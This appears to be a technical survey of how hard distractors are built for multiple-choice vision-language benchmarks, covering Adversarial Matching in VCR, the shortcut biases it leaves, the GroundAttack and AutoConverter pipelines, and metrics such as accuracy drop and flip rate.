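
$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, a_j) + \lambda \log\big(1 - P_{sim}(a_i, a_j)\big)$$

$P_{rel}$ estimates how likely $a_j$ is to be a real answer to $q_i$. It comes from a BERT model that Zellers and colleagues trained to tell a question's own answer from a random one. $P_{sim}$ estimates how likely $a_j$ is to mean the same as the correct answer $a_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts against a candidate.

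Both terms are at most zero. The first is very negative when $a_j$ is off-topic, and the second is very negative when $a_j$ is nearly equivalent to the correct answer. The second term also stops a question's own answer from being used as one of its distractors.

$P_{sim}$ is stricter than a check for paraphrases. A model predicts whether one sentence entails another, and $P_{sim}$ is the higher of its probabilities for the two directions. "An animal" should therefore count as similar to "a dog", even though the entailment only holds from dog to animal. Neither model receives the image, so Adversarial Matching in effect attacks a question-answering model without image input.

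Every question-answer pair has a weight, and maximum-weight bipartite matching pairs each question with exactly one answer, and each answer with exactly one question, so that the total weight is as high as possible. The one-to-one constraint prevents popular answers from recurring across many questions, as they would if each question took its highest-weighted answer.

Each round of matching gives every question one distractor and uses every answer once. After three rounds, each answer has been the correct option for one question and a distractor for three others, so it is correct in 25% of its appearances, which is also the chance level. In the later rounds, the program compares each candidate with all the options the question already has to avoid near-copies.

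Computing the weights takes longer than the matching. Zellers and colleagues split the data into parts of about 26,000 questions, and scoring every pair in one part would take 676 million comparisons. They therefore matched within groups of 3,000, which reduces the total to about 78 million. They also kept "he" answers and "she" answers in separate groups, since a model could otherwise reject some distractors by their pronouns.

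### A three-by-three example

Suppose three questions need distractors and three answers are available from elsewhere in the dataset. All probabilities are invented. Each cell gives $P_{rel}$, then $P_{sim}$.

| Question and correct answer | "Cloudy" | "Warm" | "Wet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the sky look like? Stormy | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| What is the weather like? Sunny | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.05 |
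| What is the road like? Dusty | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.05 |

(The answers have to come from outside the three questions. If the questions exchanged their own answers, only two arrangements would be possible, and both would contain the same three pairs of answers. The similarity penalties would add up to the same total, so $\lambda$ would have no effect.)

The next table gives the weights, first for $\lambda = 0.1$ and then for $\lambda = 1$.

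| Question | "Cloudy" | "Warm" | "Wet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | −0.27, −1.71 | −1.61, −1.66 | −2.34, −2.66 |
| Weather | −0.23, −0.27 | −0.60, −1.43 | −0.70, −0.74 |
| Road | −3.00, −3.05 | −2.31, −2.35 | −0.36, −0.41 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the highest weight in the table belongs to "Cloudy" for the weather question. A program that always took the best remaining pair would start there, then give "Wet" to the road and be left with "Warm" for the sky, for a total of −2.20. Matching instead gives "Cloudy" to the sky, where the alternatives are poor, "Warm" to the weather and "Wet" to the road. This totals −1.23, the highest of the six possible arrangements.

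The distractors are plausible, but two may be invalid: "Cloudy" for the stormy sky, as in Lu and colleagues' example, and "Warm" for the sunny weather.

With $\lambda = 1$, that arrangement's score falls to −3.55, and the best arrangement, at −2.34, has "Warm" for the sky and "Cloudy" for the weather. This removes the two doubtful distractors, but "Warm" doesn't describe what a sky looks like, so a model can reject it from the wording of the question. A higher $\lambda$ makes invalid distractors less likely and the questions easier. In this example, the best arrangement changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5. A real pool has thousands of answers and would often contain a better option for the sky, such as "Clear", but the same trade-off determines which answer is chosen.

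Zellers and colleagues tested each candidate value of $\lambda$ by having crowd workers solve 100 questions. They chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, values at which people got roughly 90% right. Human accuracy this high limits how many distractors can be invalid, but some still could be.

### How hard VCR was

These are the test results from 2018, in percent. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if both the answer and the rationale are right.

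| | Answer | Rationale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, options only | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| RevisitedVQA | 40.5 | 33.7 | 13.8 |
| BERT, question and options | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C, with the image | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

R2C is the model that Zellers and colleagues built for the task. The human figures are majority votes of five workers on 200 questions.

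BERT scored barely above chance when it was given only the answer options. On four video datasets with human-written distractors, the same kind of model scored between 33.8% and 45.8% from the options alone, where chance was 20%. The datasets differ in many other ways, but these results fit the idea that reusing every answer equally often removes clues that human writers leave behind.

The gap between people and machines is harder to attribute to the distractors. VCR has only ever had one set of distractors, so there is no clean accuracy to compare with, and its questions would be hard with almost any options.

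The scores have since risen a great deal. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best combined score had reached 70.5 by 2020. *Draw-and-Understand* (2024) reports 80.65% for a model with 13 billion parameters, close to the human 85%. That model was trained on VCR's training questions, whose distractors come from the same matching procedure, so it could have learned patterns that the procedure produces.

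### What matched distractors give away

*A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives an example of one such habit. The question is what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The correct answer is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, and one of the distractors is "She does not approve." The correct answer repeats both people and the dress from the question, so anyone can find it by looking for shared words.

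*Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts the words and short phrases that each answer option in VCR shares with its question. The correct answer has the most overlap in 66.29% of questions, a distractor has the most in 29.16%, and the rest are ties. Always picking the option with the most overlap therefore gets 66.29% of the answers right with no training and no image, while R2C scored 63.8% on the validation questions.

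(It is odd that a trained BERT model with the same words at its disposal reached only 53.8% on those questions. A later model that Wang and colleagues trained on questions and options got 67.20%.)

A high score for the overlap rule doesn't prove that trained models rely on it. Ye and Kovashka tested whether they do by replacing names with pronouns in the correct answers and pronouns with names in the distractors, which left the meaning mostly intact. On this modified test, the rule's score falls to 49.75%. Wang and colleagues ran three image-text models, VL-BERT, UNITER and VILLA, which lose only 2.9 to 4.4 points. The models seem to use the shortcut to some extent, but they clearly have other ways of finding the answer.

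The second regularity is that the correct answer is, on average, less similar to its distractors than they are to one another. Wang and colleagues turned each option into a vector and compared the vectors. The average similarity was 0.31 between the correct answer and its distractors, but 0.36 between one distractor and another. The correct answer was even more similar to the 1,000th most similar answer in the rest of the dataset, at 0.34, than to its own distractors.

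Wang and colleagues trained a model on the options alone and got 51.84%, nearly twice what Zellers and colleagues had found. They used a stronger language model, RoBERTa, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Their model may also have compared the four options with one another to find the odd one out. A model that scores each option separately can't do this, and it has few other clues because every answer is reused as a distractor equally often.

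Wang and colleagues argue that both regularities arise because Adversarial Matching chooses distractors without using the image. Whoever wrote the correct answer could see the scene and mentioned what was in it. Adversarial Matching has only the text of the question, and a question such as "Why is person2 looking down?" contains few details to match. The three distractors therefore tend to be answers that fit this wording in general, which makes them similar to one another, and the similarity penalty makes all three less like the correct answer. They also contain irrelevant details from other scenes. In a sample of 100 VCR questions, annotators found an average of 1.14 irrelevant words or phrases per distractor and 0.18 per correct answer.

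This explains the odd one out well but the overlap with the question less well, because the matching program takes the question as input. Ye and Kovashka explain the overlap more simply. People who answer in full sentences repeat the question's key words, so a borrowed answer contains the key words of a different question.

### Adding the image

To bring the image back in, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. It compares each candidate answer with every object region $v_i^k$ in the image, and the highest score counts. The new weight is

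$$W_{i,j} = \alpha \log\Big(S_{text}(q_i, a_j) + \max_k S_{image}(v_i^k, a_j)\Big) + \lambda \log\big(1 - S_{sim}(a_i, a_j)\big)$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 1$. Since the two relevance scores are added before the logarithm, a candidate can do well by fitting either the question or the image. An answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 earns as much as one with 0.5 and 0.5. The formula therefore allows the same mixture that Chao and colleagues had assembled by hand.

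Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier work for pushing distractors too far from the correct answer. Yet their own formula gives the similarity penalty 2.5 times as much weight as relevance, while Zellers and colleagues used a factor of 0.1. The factors aren't directly comparable because the scores come from different models, but the new formula doesn't obviously relax the penalty.

The matched answers were still not good enough, so ChatGPT rewrote them. Annotators first wrote distractors for about 100 questions, and a second group sent back any that failed the criteria. A distractor had to resemble the correct answer, share about as many words with the question as the correct answer did, fit the scene, be wrong, and differ from the other distractors. ChatGPT then wrote distractors for many more questions. Its prompt contained the question and correct answer, a caption, the main objects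 in the image, the words that the correct answer shares with the question and image, the ten best matched candidates, and five of the annotators' examples. ChatGPT returned three distractors for each question.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a test set of about 2,700 VCR questions. They chose questions that models failed when some inputs were missing and whose options had similar overlap. They then made about 11,000 variants of these questions. Half have new distractors, and the rest change only the image or the correct answer.

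| | All of VCR | Selected questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer overlaps the question most (%) | 66.29 | 48.70 | 43.93 |
| A distractor overlaps the question most (%) | 29.16 | 32.05 | 41.09 |
| Similarity of correct answer to distractors | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Similarity among distractors | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The overlap is almost balanced in the variants, and the correct answer no longer stands out from the other options. But selecting the questions, before any rewriting, accounts for more than half of the improvement in overlap.

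The shortcuts also remain more effective than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues retrained their partial-input models on the new data, accuracy fell from 51.84% to 46.52% with only the options, still far above chance, and from 67.21% to 61.98% with the question and options. Counting shared words evidently misses many of the clues to the correct answer.

The variants are only slightly harder for ordinary models. VL-BERT drops from 72.84% on the selected questions to 70.46% on the variants, and UNITER from 74.99% to 72.48%. Because the variants mix several kinds of change, these figures don't isolate the effect of the distractors.

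Using the image also makes invalid distractors more likely, because CLIP scores options higher when they match the picture, and such options may well be true. Wang and colleagues hired crowd workers to verify every variant.

*Understanding ME?* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, gives a rough idea of how much such checking matters. The researchers generated new questions about VCR scenes, discarded distractors too close in meaning to the correct answer, and kept the three that a vision-language model rated most relevant to the image. Individual workers chose the intended answer 83% of the time on unchecked questions and 89% on questions that other workers had checked and corrected. Each figure comes from a different sample of 100 image-question pairs, so part of the gap may be chance.

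## How do language models write hard distractors, and how far do current models fall for them?

Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite distractors that a matching program had found. Two pipelines from 2025 skip the matching and have a language model write the distractors from scratch. Zhang and colleagues built GroundAttack to remove a shortcut from existing benchmarks. A different group, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), built AutoConverter to cheaply turn open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones that are still difficult (*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*).

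### The shortcut behind GroundAttack

Across six benchmarks, small vision-language models lose fewer than ten points of accuracy on average when they don't receive the question. Zhang and colleagues call this easy-options bias. They suspected that the correct answer fits the picture better than the distractors do, so they had CLIP pick the best-fitting option without the question. It was correct 42.1% of the time.

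One of the six benchmarks, NExT-QA, asks about short videos, and its distractors are answers to similar questions that were then checked by people. Chao and colleagues had already found on Visual7W that such distractors often don't fit the picture. MMStar is a set of 1,500 questions about images. Its makers removed items that models could answer without the image, but this filter doesn't remove items that models can answer without seeing the question. The five models that Zhang and colleagues tested average 42.3% on MMStar when given only the image and options.

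Zhang and colleagues also count the affected questions, classing a question as biased if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without being given the question. By this measure, 78.6% of MMStar questions and 84.9% of NExT-QA questions are biased. These figures need some care, because one lucky guess among the five models is enough. If all five guessed at random, the share would be $1-(4/5)^5$, or 67%, with five options per question, and 76% with four.

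The share of questions that all five models get right is better evidence. It is 13.7% for MMStar and 27.2% for NExT-QA, and independent guessers would manage 0.1% at most. (Zhang and colleagues put the chance figure for five options at 3.2%, but $(1/5)^5$ is 0.032%. After their attack, all five models still answer 3.2% of the questions correctly without receiving them. They take this as a match with random guessing, but it is a hundred times too high for that.)

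### From a caption to four distractors

GroundAttack keeps the image, question and correct answer, and replaces the distractors in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, writes a detailed caption. For a photograph, its prompt asks for at least six objects with their colours, sizes and textures, and for their positions relative to one another. For a video, it works from eight frames.
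2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that cannot see the image, receives the caption, the question and the correct answer, and writes 128 wrong answers.
3. SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP, turns each of the 128 candidates into a vector. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts these vectors into four groups.
4. From each group, the program keeps the candidate that best matches the image.

If $C_1, \dots, C_4$ are the groups, $t(o)$ is the vector for candidate $o$ and $v(i)$ is the vector for the image, the distractors are

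$$d_j = \arg\max_{o \in C_j} \; t(o) \cdot v(i), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 4.$$

The program groups the candidates so that the answers it picks are varied. Suppose the best matches for a video of two dogs are "Watch the black dog", "Look at the black dog" and "Lie down on the pet bed", in that order. Taking the two highest scores would give two versions of the same answer. If the first two candidates fall into one group and the third into another, the program takes one from each. Gobbet had no such step, so it offered both "Daylight" and "During daylight".

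For videos, SigLIP's vectors for the eight frames are averaged into one, so the order of events is lost. Something that happens early in the video therefore matches just as well as something that happens late. This suits the attack, because an event from the wrong moment makes a good distractor for a question about what happens next. Qwen2.5VL-7B does worst on NExT-QA's questions about time, with 42.87% after the attack, compared with 51.75% on questions about causes and 61.26% on descriptive ones. (Time questions were already its weakest kind before the attack, at 75.06%.)

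The prompt for DeepSeek-V3 requires each distractor to describe something the video really shows without being a correct answer. These requirements can conflict when the question is what the picture shows, because almost any true statement answers it, whereas plenty of true statements don't answer a question about why somebody fell over. Even the example in the prompt is debatable. The question is what the white dog does after going to the cushion, the correct answer is "Smell the black dog", and one of the sample distractors is "Watch the black dog", but a dog that is sniffing another dog is quite likely watching it too.

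GroundAttack in effect crafts its distractors against SigLIP and relies on them to transfer to the models under attack, which its pipeline never uses. Writing the candidate distractors for NExT-QA and MMStar cost $8.75.

### How far accuracy falls

Zhang and colleagues tested five small open models. As a control, they drew four of the 128 candidates at random to show how DeepSeek-V3's distractors affect accuracy without SigLIP's selection. The figures are accuracies in percent.

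| Model | NExT-QA, original | NExT-QA, random | NExT-QA, GroundAttack | MMStar, original | MMStar, random | MMStar, GroundAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 79.56 | 65.57 | 50.36 | 62.53 | 63.33 | 51.80 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 77.94 | 64.11 | 49.90 | 54.33 | 58.87 | 47.60 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 76.60 | 63.55 | 48.42 | 56.33 | 59.80 | 48.27 |
| ViLA-3B | 61.85 | 49.68 | 37.85 | 40.53 | 41.07 | 29.87 |
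| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 59.55 | 38.31 | 25.80 | 49.33 | 39.80 | 30.60 |

(In their text, Zhang and colleagues swap the original and random figures for Qwen2.5VL-7B on NExT-QA. The values here follow their table.)

Every model loses accuracy on both benchmarks. On NExT-QA, random candidates alone account for 14.0 of the 29.2 points that Qwen2.5VL-7B loses. On MMStar, random candidates are slightly easier than the original distractors for four of the five models, so their entire drop comes from selection.

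Compared with random candidates, selected ones lower the five models' accuracy by similar amounts, between 12 and 15 points on NExT-QA and between 9 and 12 on MMStar. Most of this drop comes from matching the candidates to the image. When Zhang and colleagues took the four best matches without grouping them first, accuracy stayed within about 3.5 points of the GroundAttack figures, sometimes above and sometimes below.

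Some of the accuracy lost on MMStar may come from having more options to choose from. GroundAttack always supplies four distractors, which makes five options. NExT-QA already had five. Zhang and colleagues don't give the original number for MMStar, but it was probably four for most questions, since Zhang, Su and colleagues include MMStar in comparisons limited to four-option questions. If so, chance accuracy fell from 25% to 20%. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 60% with five. Qwen2.5VL-7B started at almost exactly 62.5%, so the extra option could explain about 2.5 of the 10.7 points it lost. For ViLA-3B, which guesses more, the same calculation gives about 4 of 10.7. The random control avoids this problem because it also has five options, and Qwen2.5VL-7B scores 11.5 points lower with GroundAttack's distractors than with the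 random ones.

MMStar divides its questions into six equal categories, and the losses are concentrated in coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole. Qwen2.5VL-7B falls from 72.4% to 40.8% in this category, which accounts for nearly half of its total loss. It barely changes on fine-grained perception, from 60.0% to 59.2%, and gains 0.4 points on science and technology. MiniCPM-V2.6, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and the other Qwen model also lose the most on coarse perception.

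One plausible reason is that a caption covers the overall scene well, which gives DeepSeek-V3 good material for distractors about it. Another is that a true description is most likely to be a correct answer when the question is about the overall scene. Zhang and colleagues had no people answer the new questions, so an unknown part of the drop may come from invalid distractors.

The caption may also explain why random candidates raised Qwen2.5VL-7B's accuracy on fine-detail questions from 60.0% to 71.6%. Presumably the caption often leaves out the details these questions ask about, so a language model that can't see the picture has to invent them.

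Another possible problem is that Qwen2.5VL-7B writes the captions and is also one of the models tested. If it misreads a picture, DeepSeek-V3 can turn the mistake into a distractor, which Qwen2.5VL-7B may then choose because it misreads the picture the same way. There is no sign of this in the totals. Qwen2.5VL-7B loses 29.2 points on NExT-QA and 10.7 on MMStar, close to the five-model averages of 28.6 and 11.0.

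DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny stands out more, losing 33.8 and 18.7 points. It is also the only model that does worse on MMStar with random candidates. The same company made the language model that wrote the distractors, though this may be a coincidence.

### Does the question matter more now?

GroundAttack was meant to make the question indispensable. The next table averages the five models' accuracy, in percent, with and without it.

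| Distractors | With the question | Without the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, original | 71.1 | 57.3 | 13.8 |
| NExT-QA, GroundAttack | 42.5 | 26.1 | 16.4 |
| MMStar, original | 52.6 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| MMStar, GroundAttack | 41.6 | 28.7 | 12.9 |

The shortcut is largely gone, since without the question the models now score only 6 to 9 points above the 20% expected from guessing. But seeing the question raises accuracy by only about 2.5 points more than it did before, because accuracy with the question fell almost as much as accuracy without it.

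If the models had understood the questions but not needed them, their accuracy with the question should have fallen less. They may have relied on matching options to the picture even when they had the question. ViLA-3B's scores on the original MMStar support this, since it gets 40.53% with the question and 39.60% without. However, invalid distractors would produce a similar pattern, because they lower accuracy whether or not the model has the question.

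GroundAttack may also create a new shortcut in the opposite direction. It picks distractors that closely match the image, but nobody picked the correct answer that way, so the correct answer may now often be the option that matches least. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scores 18.41% on NExT-QA without the question, slightly below chance, as one would expect if it still picks the best match. A model trained on such data could learn to avoid the best match instead. Zhang and colleagues don't report CLIP's performance on the new options, which would be the obvious way to check for this shortcut.

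### AutoConverter's division of labour

Zhang, Su and colleagues started from a problem with grading open-ended answers. On a popular benchmark, the official program compares a model's answer with the answer key word by word. It gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, a score of 32%, but people who read the answers put its accuracy at 88%. Multiple choice avoids this problem if someone can write hard enough distractors.

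AutoConverter gives this job to several copies of GPT-4o, each with its own prompt. Unlike DeepSeek-V3 in GroundAttack, they can see the image.

First, five proposers write distractors, one for each type of mistake that a person might make: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, reasoning badly, mishandling data, or being misled by the question. Each proposer receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and has to give a reason for every distractor. A reviewer then comments on how plausible and how difficult each one is, and the proposer revises it. Distractors that come too close to the correct answer drop out at this stage. Finally, a selector reads the remaining distractors with their reasons and keeps the three that it considers hardest. (A further pair of GPT-4o copies checks that the three are really wrong and rewrites them if necessary, which makes the questions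 somewhat easier again.)

A geometry question shows what the proposers contribute. A triangle is inscribed in a circle, with side AB as the diameter. The other two sides are 8 and 15 inches long, and the question asks for the radius. The angle opposite a diameter is a right angle, so AB is 17 inches long and the radius is 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors are 23, from adding 8 and 15 to get AB; 17, from confusing the radius with the diameter; and 9.5, from halving 17 incorrectly. Given only a one-line request for three distractors, GPT-4o offered 7.5, 12 and 10. The 7.5 is half of 15, but 12 and 10 don't correspond to any obvious mistake. The people who wrote the original question used 17, 7.5 and 8.

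In Gobbet, a hard distractor is one that a particular model scores highly, and in GroundAttack it is one that resembles the picture. In AutoConverter, it is one that would result from a mistake, but the method doesn't measure whether any model makes that mistake. GPT-4o judges which distractors are hard in the selector step, so only a test can show whether those judgements are right.

### Are its distractors harder than human ones?

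Zhang, Su and colleagues took datasets that already had human-written distractors, kept the questions with four options and had AutoConverter write new distractors. The number of options therefore stays the same. These are the accuracies, in percent, on MMMU, a benchmark drawn from exams and textbooks:

| Distractors | PaliGemma-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision | Qwen2-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
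| Human-written | 33.4 | 35.2 | 46.0 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o, one-line request | 34.2 | 40.6 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| AutoConverter | 27.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 53.6 | 40.7 |

Accuracy is on average 1.1 points lower with AutoConverter's distractors than with human-written ones, though two of the four models do better with AutoConverter's. All the figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 questions. At that size, a difference of one or two points for a single model could easily be chance. AutoConverter's distractors can fairly be described as about as hard as the human ones, which is a respectable result for exam questions.

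The comparison with the one-line request is clearer. Three of the four models score 5 to 7 points lower on AutoConverter's distractors, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 3.4 points lower. Every part of the procedure seems to contribute a little. Removing the reviewer raises average accuracy from 40.7% to 42.7%, and removing one of the five proposers raises it to between 42.7% and 44.2%, depending on which.

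Zhang, Su and colleagues also find similar or lower accuracy on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, on AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams, and on five more datasets, including MMStar.

GroundAttack lowers Qwen2.5VL-7B's accuracy by 29 points on NExT-QA, while AutoConverter lowers the accuracy of the models it was tested on by about one point on MMMU. This gap doesn't show that GroundAttack writes much better distractors, because the two benchmarks started with different kinds. NExT-QA's original distractors were borrowed answers that often didn't fit the video, so almost any distractor based on the video would be an improvement. MMMU's were written to mislead students. The two pipelines also differ in how carefully they remove correct answers. GroundAttack has no such check after the distractors are written, so any correct answers left among them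 would make its attack look stronger. A fair comparison would run both pipelines on the same questions with the same models, which neither group did.

Because GPT-4o wrote the distractors, they could favour or penalise GPT-4o. To check this, Zhang, Su and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write distractors, and compared how the three sets of questions rank a range of models. The rankings agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). That makes a large bias unlikely, but a ranking can stay the same while one model's score changes by several points.

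They then converted or rewrote questions from 20 datasets into a benchmark of 9,018 questions. The best model of the time, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 85.0%, GPT-4o 80.3% and human experts 91.7%. The weakest of the 33 models scored 36.4%. Hard distractors evidently don't make a question hard for every model, since the strong models of 2024 answered most of these correctly.

### Models from 2026

All the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a test of newer models is *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about tasks an AI agent might face, such as choosing where to click on a web page or working out how a robot should grip an object. The questions come from 23 existing datasets, many of which had no answer options.

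Where options were missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three distractors. Its prompt asked for a mix of near misses, such as a click right next to the correct button, and related but wrong answers, such as a click on the Bluetooth settings when the task calls for the Wi-Fi settings. For clicks, a program checked that the distractor lay outside the correct area. Two models then screened the questions and removed about 45% of them, and human annotators rejected about 60% of the rest as flawed or too easy. A second round of human checks followed, so invalid distractors should be much rarer here than in GroundAttack.

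Gupta and colleagues tested 22 models. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Chance is 25.

| Model | Web tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extended reasoning | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no extended reasoning | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 31.4 |

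These are low scores for strong models, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the distractors, because the benchmark has no version with easier options to provide a clean accuracy for comparison. The tasks are also hard in themselves, and the annotators had already removed the easy ones. Gemini wrote the new distractors, and Gemini models take the top two places. They could have an advantage on distractors written by their own model family, or they could simply be good models.

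On the web tasks, seven of the 22 models score below the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol without extended reasoning gets only 16.0%. Random guessing on 200 questions would score that low about twice in a thousand attempts. As with RevisitedVQA and "Shadows", something seems to be drawing the model towards wrong options. The cause is probably near misses, because all four web datasets had to be converted to multiple choice. Gupta and colleagues attribute 78% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes on web tasks to failures to find the right element on the screen. A typical failure is picking a similar or neighbouring element, which is the mistake a near miss invites.

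A proper test would take a fixed set of questions, run a 2026 frontier model on the original distractors and on generated ones, and compare. There appears to be no published result of this kind, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. Whoever runs it will have to control the order of the options. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the options for part of their benchmark, the average accuracy of five models varied between 51.7% and 57.0%, a bigger spread than the whole effect of AutoConverter on MMMU. (Shuffling hardly mattered on the benchmark by Zhang, Su and colleagues, where none of the six models they checked moved by more than about half a point.)

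### Reasoning models and misleading text

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This might protect it from distractors, because it can work out the answer before looking for it among the options, but it might also give a tempting option more chances to mislead it. Researchers have tested such models with misleading material in the question or the image, but not in the answer options.

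*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers padded the text of visual maths problems with sentences that were consistent with the diagram but useless for solving the problem. With more added sentences, the models reasoned for longer and got fewer problems right. Handwritten formulas placed around the diagram also lowered accuracy but didn't make the reasoning much longer.

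The researchers conclude that it matters whether distracting material is text or part of the image. They may be right, but on the maths problems they compared whole sentences with isolated formulas, so the content differed too. The added sentences were also merely irrelevant, whereas a wrong answer option interferes more directly because the model can choose it.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) comes closer. In its benchmark, Distract-Bench, a model plans a misleading annotation for the image of a maths or logic problem, such as a wrong angle label. The model must then work out the "trap answer" that someone who believed the annotation would reach, and check that this answer is specific, plausible and wrong. AutoConverter's proposers work in much the same way, starting from a mistake and calculating where it leads, but Distract-Bench puts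 the trap in the image. In a multiple-choice problem, the annotation can even highlight a wrong option, but the wording of the options doesn't change.

For answer options, the best available evidence is Gupta and colleagues' comparison of models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raises GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 38.2% to 55.0%, with the largest gain on the web tasks, where the model goes from well below chance to the highest score of any model. This suggests that reasoning can help a model resist near misses, although it may just make the model better at finding things on a screen. It doesn't help every model, since GLM-4.1V-9B scores 35.4% in its reasoning version and 36.3% in its base version, partly because the reasoning version sometimes gets stuck repeating the same sentence.

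## How is attack success measured, and when does the number mislead?

Researchers who generate exam questions have often relied on people to judge the distractors. Lu and colleagues wanted a measure that a program could compute on any number of questions. They chose the accuracy that a trained model loses when generated distractors replace the original ones:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{generated}}$$

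ΔAcc is measured in percentage points and is negative if the new distractors are easier. Lu and colleagues treat a higher ΔAcc as a sign of better distractors. But ΔAcc also rises if some of the generated options are correct answers, if the correct answer moves to a position the model tends to avoid, or if the new questions have more options than the old ones.

### Points lost and answers flipped

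ΔAcc compares two totals, so it doesn't show which answers changed. The flip rate shows some of these changes by measuring the share of previously correct answers that become wrong under attack.

In the following invented example, a model answers ten questions with their original distractors and then faces two different attacks.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
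| Original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 5 |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 5 |

Both attacks have a ΔAcc of 20 points, but attack A turns four of the seven correct answers wrong, a flip rate of 57%, while attack B turns two wrong, a flip rate of 29%. Their ΔAcc is the same because attack A also turns two wrong answers correct, which offsets half of its damage.

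An attack can repair a model's wrong answer because it replaces the old distractors. For example, RevisitedVQA wrongly chose "Blue and white" for the flag above the cat's head, but answered correctly once Gobbet-warmup's options replaced that distractor.

If $n$ is the number of questions, $r$ the number that the model first answers correctly, $b$ the number that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right, then

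$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b}{r}.$$

The two counts $b$ and $c$ also determine how far chance could explain the result. The standard error of ΔAcc is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

On a 500-question test, an attack that turns 20 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers correct has a ΔAcc of 2 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If it instead turns 100 correct answers wrong and 90 wrong answers correct, ΔAcc is still 2 points, but the standard error is 2.8 points, so the result is compatible with no effect on accuracy.

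The flip rate can also mislead, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It scores 62.5%, and a fifth of its correct answers are luck. If it guesses again on new distractors that are no harder than the old ones, three quarters of the lucky answers become wrong. The flip rate is then 15%, although ΔAcc is zero on average. A flip rate therefore needs a baseline, such as the flip rate when the evaluator only reorders the original options.

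Raw point drops can also mislead when comparing models, because a model with low clean accuracy has fewer points to lose. On the video benchmark NExT-QA, GroundAttack lowered ViLA-3B's accuracy by 24.0 points from 61.85%, and Qwen2.5VL-7B's by 29.2 points from 79.56%. Guessing alone would score 20%, so ViLA-3B lost a larger share of its accuracy above chance (57%, against 49% for Qwen2.5VL-7B), even though it lost fewer points.

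### Reading accuracy against chance

Accuracy near chance suggests that the model can't tell the options apart, while accuracy far below chance suggests that it prefers the distractors. RevisitedVQA's 0.01% accuracy on Gobbet-base's options is the extreme case.

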